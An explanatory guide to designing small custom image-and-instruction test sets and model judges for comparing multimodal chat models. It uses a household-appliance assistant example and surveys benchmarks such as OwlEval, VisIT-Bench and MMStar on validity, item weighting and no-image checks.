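# Small custom instruction sets and model judges for comparing multimodal chat models: how they are built, scored and checked

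## Why researchers write their own image-and-instruction tests

A multimodal chat model, such as ChatGPT, takes images and text together and replies in free text. A user might photograph a washing machine's control panel and ask which programme suits a wool jumper.

Earlier computer vision systems each did one job. An object detector drew boxes around objects, and a segmentation model assigned every pixel to a category. *Visual Instruction Tuning towards General-Purpose Multimodal Model* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these systems with models in which a written instruction sets the task. In the usual design, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, an adapter converts those numbers into the form a language model uses to represent words, and the language model writes the reply. Because the instruction can ask for almost anything, nobody can list all the correct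 replies in advance.

This makes the models hard to compare. Researchers who want to know which model is better for some purpose often write their own small test, called a custom set. It usually holds a few dozen to a few hundred images with instructions, and people or a strong language model grade the answers. Suppose a team is choosing between two assistants, A and B, for an app that helps people with household appliances. The team takes 50 phone photos of appliance panels and labels and writes 100 questions about them. Public tests with far more questions already exist, so the team needs a reason not to use them.

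### What short-answer and caption scores miss

The best-known public tests are for visual question answering. Each one pairs images with questions and short answers supplied by people. This format suited older models, which picked their answers from a fixed list. In *Towards Flexible Evaluation for Generative Visual Question Answering*, Ji, Si and colleagues (2024) report that about 98% of the answers in VQA v2, a widely used set, are shorter than three words. The 2,000 most common answers in its training data cover about 94% of its validation questions.

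Scoring is equally strict. The model's reply must have the same wording as an annotated answer, so a synonym or a plural can be marked wrong. In *MMBench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that gets no credit for answering "bicycle" where the annotated answer is "bike". *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) lists answers that received zero from automatic scoring although all five human raters had marked them correct.

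A chat model that answers in sentences does far worse under this rule. Ji and colleagues tested several models on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge. LXMERT, an older model trained on short answers, scored 37.3, while mPLUG-Owl, a chat model from 2023, scored 0.0 because all its replies were sentences. When they rescored the replies with a program trained to compare meaning, mPLUG-Owl led by 69.1 to 67.9. The zero is plainly wrong, but the small lead deserves little weight because the program's scores correlated only moderately with human grades (about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank).

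Ji and colleagues object to the obvious remedy of telling every model to answer in one word, arguing that a strict prompt can lower performance and that it puts models with a weak grasp of instructions at a disadvantage. Multiple-choice questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 match free-text replies to the answer options, the measured accuracy of one model, Qwen-VL-Plus, rose by 15 points even though its replies had not changed. Newer models follow formatting instructions more reliably, but the appliance team can still learn little from a one-word reply about the explanation its users would read.

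Caption tests have a related fault. Most older metrics score a model's caption by comparing it with captions that people wrote for the same image, without using the image itself. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the caption's word sequences also occur in the human captions, and penalizes captions that are too short. CIDEr gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across the collection. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, point out that such scores depend on the style and quality of the human captions.

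The human-written captions in COCO, the standard collection, average 10 words, according to *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025). A full paragraph about the same scene, however accurate, shares few word sequences with them. *X-Fusion* (2025) reports an extreme case in which long captions from the model InternVL received a CIDEr score of 0.00001 against the human ones.

Cheng and colleagues collected over 6,000 human choices between pairs of detailed captions and checked the metrics against them. METEOR, an overlap metric that also matches synonyms and word stems, agreed fairly well with people about individual captions. But it was systematically biased toward or against particular models, so its ranking of the models differed markedly from the human one.

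Even with better scoring, a test made of two-word answers would leave out much of what people ask for. Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *VisIT-Bench*, started from a list of 70 kinds of request that they thought a chat model should handle, including home renovation and gardening tips. Their instructions include a question about how to cook the pancakes in a photo in a healthy way, and a request for a country song title based on the advice printed on a jeep's wheel cover. HKU Business School's *Image Understanding Evaluation Datasets* include a request for a bedtime fairy tale based on a picture. None of these requests has a single right answer.

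### The parts of a custom set

A custom set has three parts: items, a scoring rule and a summary figure. Each item is one test case, with one or more images, an instruction and any reference material the grader needs. In the appliance example, an item might be a photo of an oven dial, the question "Which setting browns the top of a lasagne?" and a note that the grill symbol is the third from the left. The grader uses the scoring rule to turn answers into marks. For example, the grader could mark each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, or choose the better of two answers. The summary figure might be the percentage of acceptable answers for each assistant.

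Three properties decide how much that figure is worth.

Validity is how well a score supports the claim based on it. If the graders tend to reward long answers and assistant A writes longer ones, A's higher score is weak evidence that A reads appliance panels better.

Coverage is how well the items represent the uses or abilities that the claim is about. If 40 of the 50 photos show washing machines, the set has poor coverage of household appliances in general.

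Reliability is the degree to which a result stays the same when equivalent raters, judge runs or items replace the original ones. If two team members grade the same 200 answers and each scores a different assistant higher, the result is unreliable.

A test set can do well on one property and badly on another. For example, applying a single strict rule to 100 washing machine questions might give the same result every time without showing how well a model answers questions about ovens.

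### OwlEval, an early example

OwlEval was one of the first custom sets for multimodal chat models. Ye, Xu and colleagues at Alibaba's DAMO Academy built it for *mPLUG-Owl* (2023) to test the model of the same name. It has 82 questions about 50 images. Most of the images came from other developers' work: 21 from MiniGPT-4, 13 from MM-REACT, 9 from BLIP-2 and 3 from GPT-4. Ye and colleagues collected the other 4 themselves.

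The questions cover natural photos, diagrams and flowcharts, text in images, and creative writing. Some need outside knowledge, and others refer to a particular part of the picture. The data files released with *OwlEval* include a question about how many bedrooms a floor plan shows, which would fit an older test. They also include one that would not: "What is funny about this image? Describe it panel by panel."

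Ye and colleagues graded the answers by hand from A to D, using a scale from *Self-Instruct* (2022), a paper on text-only models. An A response is valid and satisfying, a B is acceptable but has minor errors or imperfections, a C is relevant but has significant errors, and a D is irrelevant or completely invalid.

mPLUG-Owl received an A or B on 66 of the 82 questions, about 80%. The best rival, MiniGPT-4, received 54, about 66%. mPLUG-Owl was also the only model without a D. The other rivals were OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2, LLaVA and MM-REACT, a system in which ChatGPT or GPT-4 calls on separate vision tools. MM-REACT failed to produce an answer in some cases, so Ye and colleagues ran a second comparison without those cases, and mPLUG-Owl still came out ahead.

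They also divided the questions by type of conversation. The single-turn set contains the first question about each of the 50 images. The multi-turn set contains 52 questions from conversations with follow-ups. The two sets add up to 102 questions, but at least 20 belong to both, so the model's results on the two sets are not independent.

Ye and colleagues also labelled each question with the abilities it required, from a list of six. The graders then recorded whether each answer showed those abilities. The paper gives only percentages, but they fit the question counts in the last column below.

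| Ability | What the grader looked for | mPLUG-Owl | MiniGPT-4 | Questions (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction understanding | A reply related to the instruction, correct or not | 100.0% | 97.6% | 82 |
| Visual understanding | Over 60% of the image's visual information, faithfully reported | 95.2% | 81.0% | 63 |
| Optical character recognition | Over 60% of the text in the image, faithfully reported | 56.7% | 40.0% | 30 |
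| Knowledge transfer | Knowledge carried between image and language, over 80% accurate | 87.5% | 83.3% | 24 |
| Reasoning | An essentially correct conclusion from image and text together | 80.0% | 65.7% | 35 |
| Multi-turn dialogue | Correct handling of references to earlier turns, over 80% accurate | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20 |

The lead in knowledge transfer comes from a single question, and the 20-point lead in multi-turn dialogue comes from four. But the main purpose of these labels was to compare versions of mPLUG-Owl with different training, and some of those gaps were much larger. A version without instruction training showed reasoning on 17.1% of the relevant questions (roughly 6), against 80.0% (roughly 28) for the full model.

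Two models also ranked in the opposite order on OwlEval from their order on short-answer accuracy. In *What Matters in Training a GPT4-Style Language Model with Multimodal Inputs?*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several models both on OwlEval and on a set of questions with checkable answers. InstructBLIP answered 74.5% of the checkable questions correctly, against 57.0% for mPLUG-Owl. On OwlEval, human graders gave InstructBLIP an average score of 2.04 and mPLUG-Owl 3.59. Zeng and colleagues attribute the reversal to InstructBLIP's tendency to answer in one word or phrase with no explanation. Neither ranking is right for every use, since a team that needs facts looked up would have reason to prefer InstructBLIP, while one that needs a helpful assistant might prefer mPLUG-Owl despite its additional factual errors.

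### Questions that OwlEval leaves open

The people who chose the items had also built mPLUG-Owl, one of the models being compared, but the set did not necessarily favour it. Of the 50 images, 43 came from the work behind three of its rivals, and developers tend to demonstrate their systems on images that those systems handle well. The selection may even have helped MiniGPT-4. Coverage is the clearer weakness, because images from research demonstrations are a poor sample of what ordinary users photograph.

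The same team also did the grading. Ye and colleagues don't describe hiding which model wrote each answer, or report how well the graders agreed. The headline result depends on the line between B and C, which is whether an error is "minor" or "significant". In *Self-Instruct*, the people who wrote the instructions also graded the answers, and their agreement on the same four grades had a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So careful graders still differed fairly often.

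The test images may also have been in the models' training data. mPLUG-Owl's training data included LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, and most of OwlEval's images had already appeared in other projects. Ye and colleagues report no check for overlap.

The set is also small. mPLUG-Owl led by 12 questions out of 82, and only a statistical test can show how easily a lead of that size could arise by chance. Liu and colleagues criticised human-graded sets, including OwlEval, as expensive to repeat and hard to reproduce with different graders, and warned that small sets give unstable results. Their alternative, MMBench, has 3,217 multiple-choice questions. It is cheaper to score and gives more stable results, but it cannot test whether a model explains a joke well or writes a usable set of instructions.

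### Custom sets in 2025 and 2026

OwlEval is now of historical interest, since the models it compared date from early 2023 or before. Researchers still write their own items, but many now leave most of the grading to a model judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare other models' answers, in large part because human grading takes so much time. *SenseBench* (2026), which tests how well models perceive and describe satellite and aerial images, puts 1,200 open-ended questions to each of more than 20 models. With three scores per answer and repeated trials, the total approaches 100,000 scores, or about 1,667 hours of human work at one minute each. The project used a model judge instead and compared a sample of the judge's scores with human scores.

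Cheng and colleagues made a similar change. They first asked people to grade detailed captions from 1 to 5, but the graders agreed too little, so the researchers switched to having people choose the better of two captions. Each choice took 142 seconds on average, or roughly 257 hours for the 6,522 they collected. They then built a 600-item version that a model judge scores for about $4 per model tested. The resulting ranking of models had a 94.3% correlation with the human ranking.

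*PRISMM-Bench* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models can find inconsistencies that peer reviewers had pointed out in scientific papers. Its developers also tried collecting open-ended answers from eight models and having three model judges rate them. The judges tended to give higher ratings to models from their own families, and the developers kept the multiple-choice format.

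## Deciding what the set should cover

The appliance team first has to choose a claim that its items can support. No set of 100 items can show which assistant is better with images in general, because "images" includes X-rays, memes and tax forms, and A may be better with some of these and B with others.

### From a vague question to a claim

To write the claim, the team has to decide who the users are, what they ask for, what images they send, which languages they use and how long the conversations last. Its app serves people standing in front of an appliance who don't know what to press. The team chooses five kinds of appliance (washing machines, dryers, dishwashers, ovens and microwaves), questions in English, and single-turn conversations. The claim is then that when a user sends a phone photo of the panel or label of one of these appliances and asks one question in English, assistant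 A gives an acceptable answer more often than assistant B.

Volunteers then send in photos from their homes. The team picks 10 photos of each kind of appliance, 6 clear and 4 poor (blurred, dark, tilted or spoiled by glare). Each photo gets two questions from different tasks.

| Task | Example question | On the 30 clear photos | On the 20 poor photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text or a display | "What is the model number?" | 15 | 10 | 25 |
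| Choosing a setting | "Which programme suits a wool jumper?" | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Explaining a symbol, light or code | "Why is the tap symbol flashing?" | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Giving steps | "How do I make it start at 6 a.m.?" | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | | 60 | 40 | 100 |

This table supports the overall claim if the gap between the assistants is large enough. It gives weaker support to claims about one task, which rest on 25 questions, and almost none to claims about a single cell, such as giving steps from poor photos. It provides no evidence about fridges, follow-up questions or other languages.

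If both assistants do worse on the poor photos, the team also can't conclude that photo quality is the cause, because the poor photos show different machines from the clear ones. To test that, it would need a clear and a poor photo of each panel. It can't conclude from the second row that A is better at reading panels either, since an assistant can fail the wool question by misreading the dial or by not knowing how to wash wool.

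Adding a language takes more than translating the questions. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) covers 23 benchmarks, ranging from direct translations of English material to sets developed independently for particular cultures. If the team translated its questions into German but kept its photos, it would test how well models discuss British kitchens in German, while German users would be photographing panels labelled in German.

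### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Many published benchmarks are weak at this stage. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, with 29 experts coding the papers. They examined construct validity, which is how well a test measures something abstract that can't be observed directly, such as "reasoning".

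About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, the items came only from easily available data, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.52).

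Items that are easy to collect can differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well the model handles large numbers. The appliance team would make a similar mistake if it took its photos from manufacturers' websites, where panels are sharp, well lit and seen from the front.

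The review ends with eight recommendations:

- Define what the benchmark measures, including what it leaves out.
- Keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
- Report the limitations of any reused data.
- Check for contamination.
- Compare models with statistical methods.
- Analyse the errors.
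- Explain why the score supports the claim.

On the third point, Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the possible items into groups and draws from each, as the team did with its appliances. They also argue that a small set sampled well can be more valid than a large one sampled badly, which is the review's best argument for custom sets.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". Extending a result on "appliance panels" to "images" would be a similar stretch.

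Researchers can also check a set against other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard criteria: scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). If the appliance team's reading questions work as intended, models' scores on them should correlate with scores on public tests of reading text in images, and less strongly with scores on public geometry tests. But two assistants are too few to show a correlation. The team would have to run perhaps a dozen other models on its set, which may be more work than the check is worth.

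### Where the instructions come from

The team can choose questions by thinking them up itself, sampling what real users have asked, or starting from a list of abilities to test.

Bitton and colleagues took the first approach, with a wish list of 70 kinds of request. A wish list can include questions that users rarely ask but that matter a great deal, such as whether a scorched plug is safe to use. It can also include requests that people don't make yet because current assistants handle them badly. It is biased toward what researchers find interesting or already know how to test. Bitton and colleagues adapted 25 of the 70 kinds from existing research datasets, and they acknowledge that the list may miss promising uses.

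Samples of real requests avoid that bias but introduce others. For *WildVision*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a website where visitors uploaded an image, chatted with two anonymous models and voted for the better one. They filtered out unsafe images, removed duplicates and sampled the remaining submissions for variety, which left 500 items. Visitors to such a site are not typical users. The most common image subject was entertainment, chiefly games, films and television, and Lu and colleagues report a bias toward English speakers and people interested in multimodal research.

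Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, collected 230,000 conversations from a similar but much larger site. They infer from the topics that most users work in science and technology. Even on this one site, the mix of requests depended on whether visitors chatted directly with a model of their choice or compared two anonymous ones. Direct chats contained more homework, coding and diagrams, while comparisons contained more jokes, captions and creative writing. Chou and colleagues suspect that people in direct chat were using expensive models for free for their daily tasks.

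They also made a 500-item test from these conversations, using only single-turn English requests and sampling equally from each cluster of topics, so a rare topic counts as much as a common one. The full collection has few medical, geographical or visual-assistance requests, and the release process was designed to remove images with human faces. An appliance question is close to visual assistance, so the team would find little to borrow from the collection.

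Logs from a general-purpose assistant come closer to ordinary use. In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) studied 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which users of Microsoft Copilot had uploaded an image. To protect privacy, they worked from summaries of at most 50 words written by a language model. A model then labelled each conversation with one or two of ten capabilities. The most common was recognising things in the image (12,095 labels), followed by applying knowledge (7,226) and reading text (7,136). Writing text had 3,072 labels, and judging spatial layout was the least common with 481.

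These counts are more reliable as a ranking than as exact shares. The ten counts add up to 36,772, which is less than the number of conversations, even though the paper reports that 74% of conversations needed more than one capability. The sample also leaves out business and school accounts, and it is now two years old. People also stop asking for things that an assistant does badly, so those requests become rare in any log, however useful a good answer would be.

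The remaining approach is to start from a list of abilities, such as the six in OwlEval or the many more in MMBench. The advantage is that a developer who learns that a model reads text well but misjudges positions knows what to work on. But real requests seldom call for only one ability, as the 74% figure shows, and the abilities on a list may overlap.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, tested MMBench for overlap between categories, reasoning that two categories that measure the same thing should rank models in nearly the same order. Among the 50 best models, the categories for emotions in images and for social relations gave very similar rankings, while recognising celebrities was largely independent of the rest. Among the 50 weakest models, nearly all the categories agreed. The researchers explain that weak models tend to improve at everything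 together. Overlap between categories therefore depends partly on which models are tested, and similar rankings don't prove that two categories need the same skill.

Real requests are the best starting point for the appliance team because its claim is about users. The team can take most of its questions from messages to the app's support desk and add a few rare but important ones from its own list. It can also label each question with the abilities needed to answer it, so that the team can look for patterns in the errors later.

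### Gaps and repetition in public benchmarks

Before writing new items, a team should check what existing benchmarks cover. Ye, Counts and colleagues compared their Copilot conversations with 253 public benchmarks and found that the benchmarks concentrate on perception and on reasoning toward a fixed answer. They test common requests for text, code or data analysis much less, so these open-ended tasks are natural subjects for a custom set.

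A benchmark's name doesn't reliably describe its contents. Zhang and colleagues found that 30 to 40% of the questions in MathVista, a well-known test of mathematics with images, fall outside traditional mathematics. Some are about scientific figures or everyday scenes. When they removed the general questions, MathVista's ranking of models moved closer to those of other mathematics tests.

Existing benchmarks also contain many items that add little. Zhang and colleagues drew random samples from 18 of them and found that, on average, half the items were enough to reproduce the ranking of models almost exactly (a correlation above 0.95). In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and found that 12 models of very different strength averaged above 90% accuracy on about half the items.

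The appliance team may still need more than 50 questions. Most of the benchmarks are far larger than the team's set, and ranking a wide range of models is easier than separating two good ones. Zhang and colleagues found that strong models needed more items than weak ones, and that predicting the models' actual scores took over 90% of the items.

The team also should not automatically delete every question that both assistants answer well. Removing easy questions makes differences between models stand out, but the score no longer estimates how often users get an acceptable answer. If half of what users ask is easy, a set made only of hard questions will make both assistants look worse than they are in practice.

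### Breadth and depth

When the number of items is fixed, each new category leaves fewer items for the others. Bitton and colleagues chose breadth, with 592 items covering 70 kinds of request, or about eight each. That is reasonable for an overall score, which then reflects many kinds of request, but the score for any one kind is close to useless.

With eight questions, a single answer moves the score by 12.5 points. If an assistant would answer 70% of all possible questions in a category acceptably, it will score 50% or less on eight random questions about one time in five, and 87.5% or more about one time in four. Two assistants that both have a true rate of 70% will differ by at least 25 points about 41% of the time if their errors are unrelated, and less often if they tend to fail on the same questions.

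This is why the appliance table has only four tasks. The team could have divided them into twelve, with separate rows for error codes, warning lights and care symbols, but each row would have had only about eight questions. Even 25 questions give only a rough estimate, and confidence intervals show how rough it is. The team can still use finer labels to check coverage while writing questions, as long as nobody reports a separate score for each label.

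### How the mix decides the result

An overall score is a weighted average of the category scores:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s is the share of acceptable answers in a category, w is the category's weight, and the weights add up to 1. When researchers average over all items, each category's weight is its share of the items. So whoever decides how many items to write for each category also sets the weights, often without meaning to.

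*Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the mix of prompts that Reka, an AI company, used in its own comparison of multimodal chat models. Basic image description made up 23.0% of the prompts, advanced description 20.5%, scene and document reasoning 13.0%, coding 7.7% and creative tasks 2.6%. For its text-only comparison, Reka balanced the prompts across 21 subcategories, 5 of them kinds of creative writing, which implies that creative writing made up about 24% of the set. Neither mix is wrong, but the report gives no reason for either. Because Reka published the shares, readers can see that description accounts for 43.5% of the multimodal set and discount the result if their own use differs.

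The effect on a close comparison can be decisive. Suppose that the appliance team gets the following invented results.

| Task | Acceptable answers, A | Acceptable answers, B | Share of items | Share of users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text or a display | 22 of 25 (88%) | 18 of 25 (72%) | 25% | 10% |
| Choosing a setting | 19 of 25 (76%) | 18 of 25 (72%) | 25% | 30% |
| Explaining a symbol, light or code | 18 of 25 (72%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 25% | 20% |
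| Giving steps | 13 of 25 (52%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 25% | 40% |

With the same answers and grades, A wins by 72% to 70% when scores are averaged over items, but B wins by 69.6% to 66.8% when they are weighted by what users ask for. A is ahead on three of the four tasks but weak on the one users need most. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so a fair summary is that A reads better in this sample, B gives better steps, and the choice depends on the mix of tasks.

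The same reversal occurs in published results. Yuan and colleagues scored 27 models on seven groups of abilities. Averaged over the groups, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite beat GPT-5 by 52.7 to 51.4, but averaged over the items, GPT-5 won by 52.9 to 51.5. Gemini led by almost 15 points on diagrams and text reading, while GPT-5 was ahead on expert knowledge, science and medicine. Most pairs of models were not this close, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98.

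On the WildVision site, Reka Flash had a slightly higher overall rating from users' votes than Claude 3 Opus, 1107 to 1100. It led by 45 points on requests for descriptions and trailed by about 25 on both analysis and recognition. Flash also finished just ahead of Opus in Reka's own comparison, 1082 to 1073, where description was the largest category. A set with fewer description prompts might well have put Opus first, though the WildVision results can't prove this because the raters and prompts were different.

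Near-duplicates also change the weights. If five questions ask about the child-lock symbol, that symbol counts five times. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) addresses the same problem in collections of whole benchmarks. It weights each benchmark by 1 divided by its total similarity to every benchmark in the collection, including itself, so two identical benchmarks with no other close neighbours get half a weight each. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.63 places with the adjusted weights. The adjusted ranking was not clearly better at predicting results on held-out benchmarks, so the benefit is protection against repetition. In a set of 100 questions, the team can get much the same protection by reading through them and replacing the near-duplicates.

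The team should choose its task weights before it sees any answers, since afterwards it could pick whichever weights favour the assistant it prefers. If it has reliable figures for what users ask, it can write items in those proportions, or keep 25 per task and apply the weights when it calculates the overall score. Equal numbers of items give steadier scores for the rare tasks, but the overall score is less precise when a few questions carry most of the weight. Without such figures, the team can calculate the result under several plausible mixes and report whether the winner changes.

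## Writing items that require the image

The appliance team has divided its 100 questions among tasks and can now start writing the questions, each of which a second person has to check. The main difficulty is that chat models can often answer a question about a photo without seeing it. If assistant A gets a question right that way, its mark isn't evidence that it can read a panel.

For VisIT-Bench, Bitton and colleagues planned ten items for each of 70 kinds of request, which they call instruction families. They adapted 25 families from older datasets, keeping the original images and rewording the questions as requests to a chatbot. Ten of these 25 families use more than one image per item. The other 45 families have new images and instructions. After checking, 592 items remained.

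### Choosing the image

Crowdworkers wrote the new VisIT-Bench items for $18 an hour, after passing a test of five to ten sample tasks. They looked for images on Openverse, a search engine for openly licensed material. The published dataset records a licence for each new image, while images from older datasets keep their original terms.

The appliance team's volunteers own their photos, so the team needs their permission to store the photos, send them to the companies that run the assistants and, if it plans to release the set, publish them. The team should also delete location data from the files and check for faces reflected in oven doors. It can blur the serial numbers on labels and leave the model numbers readable.

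### Writing the instruction

For each new family, Bitton and colleagues gave the crowdworkers a seed example with an image, an instruction and a sample response. The seed for "Contextual Knowledge of Events" was a photo of Martin Luther King Jr. with the questions "Why is he waving? What happened in this event?" The worker then found another image and wrote a new instruction that tested the same thing. Writers can grasp a seed more quickly than a definition, but they may copy its form, so the appliance team might give them two or three dissimilar seeds for each task.

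The wording of a question can make the image unnecessary. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, found two forms of this problem in popular benchmarks. Some questions contain their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Others, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" next to a map, need only general knowledge. They suggest asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead, so the model has to find the state on the map.

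Naming the subject of an image in the question can make the image unnecessary. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes 1,813 factual questions about the subjects of images, which test how complete a model's answers are. When the researchers rewrote the questions to name the subject, all but 7 could be answered from text alone, and nearly every model scored 10 to 20 points higher without the image. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, which suggests that identifying the subject did little to separate strong models from weak ones.

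Yes-or-no and left-or-right questions have a different problem, since a model can get about half of them right by guessing. The appliance team's drafts include examples of each problem.

| Draft question | Likely answer without the photo | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| "Why is the tap symbol flashing?" | The water supply is probably shut off. | "Why is this light flashing?" |
| "Is the oven set to fan or grill?" | "Fan", which may well be right | "What is the oven set to?" |
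| "Which programme suits a wool jumper?" | The wool or delicates programme | Same question, with a photo of a machine that has neither |
| "What is the model number?" | Nothing useful | None |

Replacing "the tap symbol" with "this light" makes the questions less realistic in some cases, because some users do name the symbol. If users often name it in the support messages, the team should keep some questions that do the same, since its claim covers them. It can label those questions and report a separate result for the questions that need the photo.

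### Writing the reference material

For every VisIT-Bench item, a crowdworker read the instruction and wrote a caption for the image. The caption had to be detailed enough for someone to carry out the instruction without seeing the image. If the question was whether a wheelchair user could enter a shop, for example, the caption described any ramps and obstacles. GPT-4 then wrote a reference answer from the caption and the instruction alone. During scoring, the caption also gives a text-only judge a description of the image.

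Bitton and colleagues tested these instruction-specific captions on 150 single-image items. GPT-4 carried out the instruction correctly 91% of the time from these captions, and 31% of the time from generic captions by BLIP-2, a captioning model of the period. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having people write the captions and how much from the writers knowing the instruction. Testing generic captions written by people would have shown how much each mattered. Newer models write much fuller captions, but even a long caption can omit the detail that a question depends on.

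In the appliance set, the caption "a close-up of an oven control panel" would not help answer the question about browning a lasagne. A useful caption lists the symbols on the dial in order and gives the position of the pointer.

Some sets use a list of criteria instead of a caption. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of everyday visual inference, such as judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Each item has a reference answer and one or more criteria (about 71% have only one), and an answer must meet all of them. For the wool question, the appliance team could require that the answer name the hand-wash programme and not recommend a hot wash. The writer should take such facts from the machine's manual and list any other acceptable answers.

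### Checking and piloting

In VisIT-Bench, crowdworkers checked each reference answer that GPT-4 had written. If it was wrong, they recorded whether the caption lacked detail or GPT-4 had made the mistake. For single-image items, they accepted 91.5% of the references, attributing errors to the caption in 3.6% and to GPT-4 in 3.8%. For multi-image items, they accepted only 63.0%, attributing errors to the caption in 6.0% and to GPT-4 in 30.0%.

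A checker who reads a fluent answer before working out their own can easily miss a mistake in it. The appliance team has only 100 questions, so it can have a second person answer each one from the photo and the manual before seeing the reference answer. If the two answers differ, the wording may be ambiguous, the photo may be unreadable or one of the two people may be wrong.

Guo and colleagues used three rounds of independent review. Each reviewer could pass an item, drop it or send it back to its author, and a revised item had to start again from the first round. Of 3,466 items, 1,164 passed the first round, 559 the second and 522 the third, or 15.1% overall. The rate is much lower than VisIT-Bench's partly because the reviewers had more reasons to reject an item. They dropped items without one agreed answer, and items that could be answered just by looking closely at the image, since the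 test was meant to require inference. Even so, one published question is whether actors in white costumes are touching anyone else on stage, which also seems answerable by looking closely.

Twenty people then answered the final items under the same conditions as the models and scored 93.1%. They were unsure about 63 of the 522 items but still scored 85.7% on those. These scores are good evidence that most items are answerable. A smaller version would be a sensible pilot for the appliance team, which could write ten questions, give them to a few colleagues and rewrite any they misread.

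The team should not use the pilot to look for questions that assistant A gets wrong. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a set of 235 items based on questions from students in an AI course, deliberately focuses on tasks that seem simple to people but are hard for current models, which helps developers find weaknesses. But if the appliance team kept questions that A had failed without also piloting them on B, B would have an unfair advantage.

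### Running the no-image test

In a no-image test, the team sends each question to several models without the image and grades the replies as usual. If a model answers correctly, the team rereads the question to check whether it requires the image.

The prompt affects the result. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the test on GPT-5.1. In one, they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. In the other, they gave it only the question, as though an image were attached, and it scored higher in most categories. They suggest that the model then behaves as if it had seen a picture and uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing, though they haven't established the mechanism. A test that asks for guesses may therefore miss some weak items.

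Refusals and empty replies need separate counts. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models received 4,751 questions with and without images. Under a tight limit on reply length, GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 78.9% of cases without the image and 38.4% with it. Counting these empty replies as wrong answers would make the questions seem to need the image far more than the evidence shows.

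A model can also be right by luck. If it guesses three times at a question with two possible answers, it has a 50% chance of being right at least twice and a 12.5% chance of being right every time. Repeated runs and the model's stated reasons help distinguish a lucky guess from a question whose text reveals the answer.

Some developers ask a model to judge whether the text contains the answer, instead of having it try to answer from the text. *MemLens* (2026), a test of memory over long conversations with images, rejects items this way. Its prompt tells the judge to pass a question if the text allows only an educated guess. But an educated guess can still earn marks, so having a model attempt the question gives better evidence of whether it requires the image. *MemLens* also checks whether the image and question together are enough to determine the answer. The appliance team needs that check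 for its blurred photos.

### How well models answer without images

The no-image test became prominent in 2024, when Chen and colleagues gave 22 text-only models the questions from six visual benchmarks. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without images, against 22.1% for random choice. The version of Gemini Pro that was given the images scored only 44.4%. For their own benchmark, MMStar, Chen and colleagues excluded every question that more than two of eight text-only models could answer, then selected 1,500 of the rest by hand.

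GPT-4o later answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images, according to Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. A revised benchmark, MMMU-Pro, leaves out questions that text-only models could answer, but Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could still answer 829 of its 1,730 questions without images. Without images, the four models they tested kept an average of 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks.

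In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,116 questions about laboratory results, and removed or revised those that could be answered from the text alone. They then tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on their own recent set.

| Source | Test | Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
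| Asadi and colleagues | MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| Han and colleagues | Science Edge Evaluation | Average of 28 models | 35.5% | 21.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Humanity's Sixth Sense | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 6.6% |

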